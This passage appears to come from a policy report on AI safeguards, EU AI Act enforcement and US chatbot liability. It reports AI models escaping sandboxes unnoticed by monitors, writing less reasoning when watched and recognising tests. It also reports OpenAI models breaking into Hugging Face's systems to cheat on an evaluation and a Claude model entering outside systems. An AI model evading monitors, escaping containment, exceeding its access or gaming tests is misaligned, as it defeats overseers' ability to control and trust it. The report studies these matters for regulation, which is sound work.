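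Nearly all of these figures come from the company that sells the product. Outsiders can check some of them by asking the model harmless academic questions and counting the blocks, as an anonymous tester did in seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The tester warns that the filter runs on Anthropic's servers and can change while the model stays the same, so any such result describes the filter only at the time of the test. The same applies to an inspector's test. A service could also meet China's 5% limit on wrongful refusals while blocking most questions about virology, if the question bank contains few of them.

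### Two filters in a row

If one filter misses 5% of dangerous requests, a second filter might seem to reduce the misses to 5% of 5%, or one in 400. The correct calculation is:

*P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)*

Two filters that each miss 5% of dangerous requests will together miss 0.25% only if they fail independently. Suppose instead that both learned from the same examples, and neither has seen requests in a particular regional dialect. A dangerous request in that dialect gets past both. If the second filter misses 60% of the requests the first one missed, the combined miss rate is 3%, which is better than 5% but much higher than 0.25%.

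A second filter also produces false alarms. The following table shows the results of applying two filters, each with a 5% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate, to the same 10 million requests.

| Arrangement | Dangerous requests missed, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 5 | 40,000 |
| Either filter can block; independent errors | 0.25 | 80,000 |
| Either filter can block; identical errors | 5 | 40,000 |
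| Both filters must agree; independent errors | 9.75 | 160 |

Requiring both filters to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but almost doubles the misses. Anthropic's two-stage design avoids this problem by making the first filter much more sensitive than the second. The first filter escalated about 5.5% of all traffic, far too much to refuse, but users noticed nothing because the second cleared nearly all of it.

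Cunningham and colleagues also measured how far their filters' errors overlapped, using about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. Two filters that each read the conversation's text tended to make similar mistakes. A filter that read the model's internal calculations made mistakes that were more independent, and combining it with a text filter blocked more attacks than combining two text filters. The researchers chose each filter's weight using the same attacks they used for scoring, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

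The number of safeguard layers a provider uses is weak evidence of how well they work. A useful safety case would include how often the second layer catches attacks the first one misses, which the provider can measure by running both on known attacks.

Layers can also fail together without an attack. Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports one such failure, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that might have revealed the gap.

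About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these users, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for. Identity checks were supposed to be a separate safeguard, but they were weak for the same users whose filters were off.

Anthropic later had another model read every message that people sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate attack testing. The review found little sign of serious misuse. But for eleven months, a filter that performed well in published tests had no effect for a large group of users, and laboratory tests of the filter would not have revealed the problem.

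### Monitoring agents and recognising tests

Filters look for dangerous content, but an agent's monitor has to judge whether a series of actions is going wrong. AISI tested this kind of monitoring by asking models to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the results.

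In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alert. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model in the study, which AISI identifies only by a code name, so the trend isn't uniformly upward. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

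A monitor that also reads the model's reasoning should do better, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, while the best earlier model managed problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do more without written reasoning needs to write less of its plan where a monitor can see it. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

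AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The institute still considers monitors useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. A provider whose case for release depends on a monitor therefore has reason to repeat the tests with every new model instead of relying on the previous model's score.

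Models also increasingly recognise tests, which makes test results weaker proof of compliance. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. A model can consider this without acting on it, and Anthropic looked for a link between the two by examining the model's internal calculations. According to the result cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), awareness of the test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's test conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

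A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, which is most serious when the test measures the model's own conduct, such as whether it refuses a request or respects a limit on its permissions. There is no comparable reason for a separate filter that only scores text to perform better when tested. Recognising a test also doesn't help a model that never learned the dangerous material, although a poor score could still mean that the model is deliberately underperforming.

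## How is compliance judged, and by whom?

A filter that misses 5% of dangerous requests in testing can satisfy one provision of the AI Act and fall short of another. The provisions set different standards and different authorities apply them, so the miss rate alone does not determine whether the filter is lawful.

### The legal yardsticks compared

| Where the yardstick appears | Wording | What the provider has to show | Does cost count? | Who reviews it |
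|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9, high-risk systems | Reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" | No workable design measure would reduce the risk further, and the remaining risk is acceptable | The text doesn't mention it, but probably | A national authority, or the AI Office if the provider also developed the model |
| Code of Practice, safeguards | "Appropriate" | The safeguards withstand attack well enough to keep systemic risk acceptable | Not mentioned, though measures must be proportionate to the risk | AI Office |
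| Code of Practice, testing | "At least state-of-the-art" | The tests use the most advanced methods available | Same | AI Office |
| Article 5, intimate images and child abuse material | "Reasonable and adequate" | The safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the material | "Reasonable" leaves room for it | A national authority, or the AI Office if the provider also developed the model |

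Suppose a provider's filter misses 5% of dangerous requests, and an affordable replacement would miss only 2%. Under the wording of Article 9, the provider should install the replacement even if the old filter left an acceptable risk, because a further reduction is feasible. Under the Code, the provider may keep the old filter if it can justify the remaining risk. Under Article 5, much depends on what comparable products achieve, and if most of them miss 2%, the old filter is behind the state of the art.

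### "Appropriate" and "state of the art" in the Code

The Code's glossary, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, defines three terms. **Best practice** is what providers of the most capable models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk at a given time. **State of the art** is the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A measure is **appropriate** if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it is best practice, state of the art or something newer.

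"Appropriate" therefore sets no fixed standard, but the Code's first recital states that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. This exception is hard to meet because few providers can conclusively rule out a risk from a model that millions of people use.

The Code sets a higher standard for measurement than for safeguards. It expressly requires state-of-the-art methods for evaluating a model, modelling its risks and testing whether its safeguards work, but the safeguards themselves only have to be appropriate. An ordinary filter may therefore be enough if the company tests it very well, but a company that tests poorly does not comply, even if its filter is excellent.

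The Act uses "state of the art" differently from the Code. Articles 8 and 50(2) refer to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which would hardly include a method that only one laboratory has tried. The Act's meaning is closer to what the Code calls best practice.

The difference matters most when only one company has a safeguard. Suppose a developer invents a filter that stops ten times as many jailbreaks as any other, at little cost. A rival developer has an equally capable model and an older filter.

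| Status of the new filter | Best practice? | State of the art? | What the rival has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inventor keeps it secret | No | Arguably, but the rival can't know about it | Justify its own filter on its own results |
| The inventor publishes the method | Not yet | Yes | Adopt it, match its results another way, or show that the older filter is enough |
| Most providers use it | Yes | Only if nothing better exists | Explain any decision to do without it |

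The inventor of the secret filter has to describe it in its Model Report, so the AI Office knows that better protection is possible. Because the office has to keep that description confidential, it can press the rival to do better but can't explain how.

Once the inventor publishes a method, the rival can still use a different one if it achieves equal or better safety more efficiently. The Code counts such alternatives as advances in the state of the art. Signatories that rely on a best practice or state-of-the-art method for compliance must record why they chose it, and the AI Office can ask for that record. Under the definition of "state of the art", a company isn't excused because none of its competitors has adopted a method yet, which is the usual defence when a standard depends on industry custom.

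### What a harmonised standard would change

Companies usually want something more definite than "appropriate", and in most EU product law they get it from harmonised standards. The Commission requests a standard from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, which draft it and vote on it. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product built to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

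Under the presumption, a recruitment firm that shows it followed the standard doesn't also have to persuade an authority that its way of managing risk satisfies Article 9. To find the firm non-compliant, the authority has to identify something the standard doesn't cover or find evidence that the tool is non-compliant anyway.

Following the Code of Practice does not create a presumption of compliance. The AI Office can accept that a company follows the Code and still ask whether the risks from its models are acceptable. But signing helps because the company and the office work from the same list of questions, and because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

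CEN and CENELEC's work concerns high-risk systems. The Commission's original request, in 2023, covered ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Two of the resulting drafts bear directly on mitigation by design:

- **prEN 18228**, on risk management, is meant to support Article 9. It deals with how a provider identifies, evaluates and controls risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
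- **prEN 18286**, on quality management, is meant to support Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for matters such as design control, testing, data management and incident reporting. It reached public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote, in October 2025.

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft standard, and a draft gives no presumption of conformity. The delay in finishing such standards was one reason the EU postponed Article 9.

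The 2023 request did not include a standard on general-purpose models, although Article 40 of the Act also provides for requests on model providers' duties. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter hoped the chapter could be a starting point for global standards. The recruitment firm may well get a presumption of conformity for its tool before the developer can get one for the model inside it.

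### Standards for a process and standards for a product

Some companies already advertise certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its requirements include a policy, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a routine for correcting faults. An outside auditor can certify a company against it. ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, is guidance on managing AI risk and can't be used for certification.

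Neither standard gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, and there is a good reason not to treat them as equivalent to the European drafts. ISO/IEC 23894 follows a general tradition of defining risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. For example, a biased tool for ranking applicants may pose a serious risk to the people it rejects but little risk to the firm's objectives if nobody complains.

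A certificate for a process also reveals little about the product. Two companies can have the same procedures for testing filters, the same management responsibilities and the same annual audit, while one company's filter misses 5% of dangerous requests and the other's misses 40%. The auditor checks that each company measured its miss rate, recorded it and decided what to do about it. Only a product standard would specify the test and the maximum miss rate.

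Standards with fixed pass marks are normal for machines. A standard for saws can specify how many seconds the blade may take to stop, and that number stays useful for years because the hazard doesn't change in response to the brake. Tests for AI models can become outdated sooner, because attackers adapt to filters and developers can train a model on a published test until it passes. China's standard for generative services shows that a regulator can still set pass marks, although providers can partly prepare their models for the tests. A sensible European standard for models would probably fix the testing method, such as who attacks, for how long and with what access, and keep the questions secret, but somebody would still have to choose the pass mark.

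### The evidence that the Code demands

Without a product standard, the quality of a provider's evidence matters more. The Code requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into three properties.

**Internal validity** means that the result is accurate for the test itself. The Code's examples include large enough samples, repeated runs and keeping test questions out of the training data. Sample size alone disposes of many impressive claims. Suppose testers attack a filter 100 times and never succeed. If the filter's true failure rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no failure would be:

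*0.97^100 ≈ 0.05*

Even with no failures in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could be about 3%. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. This claim also assumes that the attempts resemble what real attackers will do.

**External validity** means that a test result also holds outside the test. A company can support it by documenting how the test environment differs from real use and by testing in varied environments. External validity is harder to establish for models that detect when they are being tested.

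Reproducibility means somebody else can get the same result with the same data, code and settings. The Code suggests securely sharing the test data and code with the AI Office, or having independent groups repeat the work.

To draw out everything the model can do, testers must give it the tools it will have in real products and match the skill of likely attackers. A model that fails a hacking task in a plain chat window may succeed once it has a terminal and can retry for a day. The Code names fine-tuning, extra computing time and better prompts as ways to uncover such abilities. It also requires methods that make the model less likely to underperform deliberately.

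The Code also requires independent evaluators to test the model, and defines them as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. It does not specify when payment from the company makes an evaluator dependent. Evaluators need to be paid, and a single contract hardly makes a laboratory dependent, but a laboratory that earns most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet the definition.

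After release, the company must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. The company may not train on evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Its disclosure procedure can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms matter because evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill for access have a reason to be lenient.

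### Which authority supervises which product

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office and national authorities divide the supervision of systems built on those models. If a developer builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office generally supervises both. If a recruitment firm builds a tool on that developer's model, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model.

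The arrangement makes sense for the chatbot because its safety depends on both the model's refusal training and the filters around the model, and one authority can examine both together. For the recruitment tool, the national authority may find a bias caused by a model it can't supervise. National supervision has also been slow to start. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026).

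The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that a downstream provider, such as the recruitment firm, can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2) that a model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. If the developer refuses to reveal what it knows about bias in the model, the firm can report that. It may hesitate to accuse the company it rents the model from. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026) notes that two of the AI Office's three channels require complainants to give their names. The office has a separate channel for whistleblowers.

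### The AI Office's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) calls the Commission's enforcement powers significant.

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must explain its purpose |
| 92 | Test the model, or appoint experts to do so, with access up to and including source code | The information gathered is insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigation |
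| 93 | Require risk mitigation, or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For mitigation of systemic risk, an evaluation must first have raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with turnover above €500 million. A developer with turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Withholding information or access can itself lead to a fine.

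For design duties, the condition on mitigation matters most. The AI Office can't require a stronger filter merely because it suspects the current one is weak. It first needs an evaluation that gives it solid grounds, so its power to require changes to a product depends on its ability to test that product.

That capacity is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began. A year earlier, the Code's lead drafters had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit, with competitive salaries and fast enough recruitment to attract technical experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Outside contractors can fill part of the gap, as they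 already do for biological threats, but the office still needs staff who can recognise a bad test, whether it comes from a contractor or a developer.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent companies letters titled "Simple request for information". Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, found the requests less simple than their title suggests.

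Most of the letters apparently concerned copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety and security. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects she described:

- how the company keeps people, or an AI, from stealing the model;
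- how much access it gives outside evaluators;
- what it does with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how it monitors use of the model after release.

None of these directly concerns whether refusals or filters work. The AI Office began with what it can check from documents, which is reasonable for a small team three weeks after its powers took effect. It wrote to only some providers, because it had already been in close contact with others. The European Commission describes a year of "technical compliance dialogues" before enforcement began, in which providers explained their practices and the AI Office suggested improvements.

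A company that ignores such a request gets another, and after that it risks a fine. An incomplete answer is harder to deal with, because the office has to know what is missing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers made this point. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own way to verify claims about computing power and test results.

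### Who signed the Code

Most of the providers concerned have signed the Code, according to the European Commission. The first list, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It did not include the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

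Companies may legally refuse to sign the Code. Article 55 still applies to Meta, which refused, as it does to signatories such as OpenAI, and Meta has to explain its own method of compliance to the AI Office. The office will probably compare that method with the Code, because it has no other detailed description of compliance. A company that doesn't sign avoids the Code's deadlines and formats but has no assurance that the office will require less of it.

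Signing hasn't spared companies from scrutiny either. The two providers closest to a formal investigation, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both signatories.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models, including its flagship Sol, escaped a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation the company was running. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on the evaluation.

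The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The first report covers the chain of events, the harm and the company's response, but the root cause analysis can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the hack. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if the notification followed the post, or if the Commission knew and Parliament didn't. Either way, the information came from OpenAI, and the AI Office had no monitoring of its own that would have revealed the breach.

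An earlier incident is more concerning. In May, OpenAI's models escaped another test and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) states that the Commission admitted OpenAI had never submitted the report the Act required. A reporting duty works only if the company recognises an incident and chooses to disclose it, or if somebody else notices.

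Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had entered the systems of three organisations during testing. The AI Office found the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews reporting. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A good answer has to describe what the company rebuilt, so these questions come much closer to design than the August ones.

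By 6 December the Commission had announced no further action, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

Any such case would have to overcome the objection that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and that these accidents happened in tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, so whether it applies to unreleased models is a complex question of interpretation.

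The Commission says the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk lasts from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this because it expressly includes risks from a model's development, which would mean little if every accident before release were exempt. The argument is stronger still for a model that was already on sale when it escaped, because the exemption covers only what happens before release. Companies have their strongest defense when they never released the model, since their duties as its provider arguably never began. Even then, the failure may lie in how the company assesses risk across all its models, including the ones it sells.

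If the AI Office finds a breach, it will have to decide what to ask for. The most severe measure is recall. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned it in September as a possibility in extreme cases. Recall suits this incident badly because taking a product away from customers doesn't repair a company's test environment. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin told Soares that providers can simply say they have shut one model down and moved to another. He would prefer regulators to specify which mitigations they may require, such as cutting off internet access until the provider has fixed the safety problem. Such a cut-off is a design measure in the ordinary sense. An inspector could check it, and it would have stopped these models wherever it held.

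### Are these political choices?

All of this assumes that a company may decide how much risk is acceptable and that the Commission may then agree or disagree. Palumbo argues, in a study of systemic risk in EU digital law, that the EU's treaties may not allow this arrangement.

The argument starts from a 1958 judgment, *Meroni v High Authority*, in which the EU's Court of Justice limited the powers that a public authority could delegate to private bodies. Under later cases, the legislature can delegate technical decisions that a court can check against objective criteria, but not political ones, which involve weighing conflicting interests with wide discretion. In a case about border surveillance at sea, the Court added that the legislature itself may need to decide on rules that allow serious interference with fundamental rights.

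Palumbo applies this to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act together. Both require companies to protect interests that people dispute, including "society as a whole", and neither defines how much risk to them is tolerable. The company decides that in its risk assessment. The Commission, an executive body, supervises the result and so shares in the choice. Parliament and the Council never vote on it, and technical terms such as "tiers" and "margins" make it hard for anyone outside the field to object.

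Suppose a developer concludes that its chatbot could manipulate voters and trains it to avoid all questions about elections. Millions of people lose a source of information, some of it accurate and useful. Another developer accepts more risk and lets its chatbot answer. Each developer has weighed free access to information against the integrity of elections, the kind of decision parliaments exist to make. Palumbo finds this problem clearest on online platforms, which remove people's lawful posts, and claims only that something similar could happen with AI models.

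One reply is that the legislature did make the essential decisions, namely which models to cover, which kinds of harm count and what happens to companies that ignore them. Palumbo answers a similar defence of the Digital Services Act by arguing that words such as "reasonable" and "proportionate" can be read to support almost any decision, and "acceptable" in the Code is no more precise.

A better reply is that developers already had this power. OpenAI could decide how dangerous its models may be because it built them. No law gave it that power, and without Article 55 it would exercise it alone. On this view, the Act delegates little to developers and takes away some of their freedom by making them justify their decisions to a public body that can test their models and fine them. The *Meroni* principle limits how authorities delegate public power, and a manufacturer's judgement that its own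 product is safe enough isn't obviously public power.

This reply works well for nerve agents and cyberattacks, because almost everyone agrees that these harms are bad and testers can measure much of what a model adds to them. It works less well for manipulation, where people disagree about what the harm is, and it doesn't cover the Commission. When the Commission's AI Office tells a company that a model scoring 22% on a biological test is too dangerous, it is exercising public power, and the Act sets no threshold for it to apply. Legislators could set one, or at least a method for choosing it, without designing any filters themselves.

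The Court of Justice has never decided how far these limits apply to risk-based regulation. A company that the Commission fines under Article 55 could ask the Court to decide this.

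## When does a court call an AI product defective?

Courts usually examine a product's design only after it has hurt someone and the injured person or their family sues for compensation. The court then asks whether the company should have built the product differently. If so, the company pays, and its competitors learn that leaving out the same safeguard can be expensive. Courts can therefore impose design duties that no statute names. The first prominent lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide began in October 2024, before either California or New York had passed its law on companion chatbots.

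### The American tests

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and state courts use two main tests for a defective design.

Under the **consumer expectations** test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a reasonably foreseeable use. Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, but few expect one to encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts. The test works less well for technical safeguards, because consumers have no expectations about how many jailbreak attempts in a million a filter against biological misuse should let through. California's courts don't allow the test when a jury would need experts to explain how safe the product should be.

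The **risk-utility** test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. Section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary by the American Law Institute, sets out the best-known version. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks, and omitting it made the product "not reasonably safe". The claimant has to propose the alternative, such as the same chatbot with a filter that stops conversations about suicide methods. The Restatement's commentary adds that a warning is no substitute when the company could reasonably have designed the risk out. Guide 51 sets the same order of priority.

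The Restatement doesn't bind the states. California lets a claimant use either test. Under its version of risk-utility, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court refused in 2015 to make claimants prove an alternative design. The most important chatbot cases come from these two states.

### A safeguard that costs $2 million a year

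Suppose a chatbot company could add a filter that costs $2 million a year to run and prevents three incidents a year, each causing $1 million of harm. Leaving the filter out looks unreasonable, because it saves the company $2 million a year but costs other people $3 million.

But the filter also blocks harmless questions, some of them urgent, such as a parent asking which household cleaners are poisonous. If these wrongful refusals cause $1.5 million of harm a year, the filter's total cost is $3.5 million, and leaving it out looks reasonable. The same is true whenever wrongful refusals cause more than $1 million of harm a year.

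The claimant can then propose a more precise filter, which might cost $2.2 million and cause only $300,000 of harm through wrongful refusals.

| Design | Running cost | Harm from wrongful refusals | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter, ignoring refusals | $2m | not counted | $3m | $1m |
| First filter, counting refusals | $2m | $1.5m | $3m | −$0.5m |
| More precise filter | $2.2m | $0.3m | $3m | $0.5m |

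The value placed on the harm matters even more. US agencies often value a prevented death at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. If one of the three incidents were a death valued at $10 million, even the first filter would prevent $12 million of harm and easily justify its cost.

Juries rarely make this calculation so explicitly. They also hear from the family of one teenager who died, but not from the thousands of people whose harmless questions the model refused to answer. A company that wants a jury to consider those people needs to have measured how often its model refuses harmless requests, as some developers now do.

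A claimant may have more trouble if the alternative design is a retrained model instead of a filter. Retraining can change many behaviours at once, and the same model may answer the same message differently on two occasions, so it is hard to prove what a retrained model would have told a particular user. A filter is much easier to test, because an expert can run the recorded conversation through it and see whether it would have intervened.

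### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, most of them created by other users. Garcia alleged that her son died because of long, intimate conversations with these characters, as Harrison Dupré recounts in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The complaint alleged design faults that included characters that seemed human, no proper age check and no effective way to keep sexual content from minors.

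In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in central Florida, let most of the case continue, including the strict-liability claim for defective design. Under strict liability, the claimant has to prove a defect, but not that the company was careless. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), Conway expressly rejected the companies' blanket argument about software. She also let the strict-liability claim continue against Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying model. Any developer that supplies a model for somebody else's companion chatbot could face a similar claim.

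The ruling did not find Character.AI defective, because at that stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would be enough to win. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the missing age check made the product defective.

The case probably still affected the product. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters, although it was also under pressure from legislators and regulators by then.

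On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and would seek a buyer through a court-supervised sale. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Lawsuits were only part of the problem; Harrison Dupré also describes significant trouble with revenue. Bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against a company, and secured lenders usually get paid before people with injury claims. Compensation after an injury is a weak safeguard if the company has run out of money by then.

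### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

The parents of Adam Raine, the teenager for whom California named Adam's Law, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* makes separate claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. A win on failure to warn might only lead OpenAI to give clearer warnings, whereas a win on design would press it to change ChatGPT.

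The Raines allege that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). This allegation is unusually helpful to a claimant who has to show an alternative design, because if it is true, OpenAI can hardly argue that such blocking was impossible. OpenAI could still argue that recognising a song lyric is easier than recognising a crisis, and that ending the conversation might leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to.

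The Raines also rely on the consumer expectations test, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. This test lets them argue about what a family would expect from ChatGPT without first establishing which filter OpenAI should have used.

The Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) put Raine and other ChatGPT cases before one judge on 3 February 2026 and paused challenges to the complaints. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases. The claimants say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. They blame missing safety features and a "sycophantic" design, meaning one that flatters and agrees with the user. Sycophancy comes from training, so it is harder to isolate than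 a missing filter, but a developer can compare versions of a model that agree with users more or less often.

The coordination order is the latest reported step in Raine. None of the twelve cases has a reported verdict, and the pause has delayed a ruling on whether California law treats ChatGPT as a product.

More people are suing. In one federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg says that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case because a similar one was already before the California courts. He refused in April 2026 and accused OpenAI of having "repeatedly" misstated the law, Courthouse News reported. His ruling concerned only which court should hear the dispute.

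In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal nonprofit, announced three more suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states' complaints share long identical passages and that many of the accusations resemble earlier ones against Meta over social media. Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other claimants to model their suits on the Florida complaint and legislators to use it to identify chatbot features they might ban.

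The social media cases suggest that many of these disputes will settle. A federal judge approved a $17.1 billion deal between Meta and 29 states in August 2026 (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). In November, Snap settled with two claimants during jury selection. A settlement can make a company redesign its product, but it doesn't establish for other companies which design would have been lawful.

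### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

Character.AI's main defence in Garcia was the First Amendment, which protects free speech. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company compared the case to failed lawsuits that blamed suicides or violence on songs, films and video games. On this view, a court that makes a company pay for its chatbot's words is restricting what the public may read.

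Conway was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. The ruling, which *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* describes as cautious, left Character.AI free to argue the point again. Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025, and the case then settled, so no higher court has reviewed the question.

The defence is strongest when the claim concerns an idea. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it fails to do what it was designed to do. A chatbot has features of both books and software, since it gives people information but also generates its text for one user and adapts to that user's replies.

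The defence is weaker against a claim about a missing age check or time limit, because a court can require either without deciding what the chatbot may say. Claimants therefore have good reason to describe the defect as a missing feature of this kind. A filter for suicide methods falls in between, because it is a technical feature but its purpose is to stop the chatbot from saying certain things.

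### Product or service?

Strict product liability covers products, while someone who sues over a service usually has to prove carelessness. Character.AI argued that it provided a service. Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims that its design caused the harm, but not for claims that depend on the ideas its characters express.

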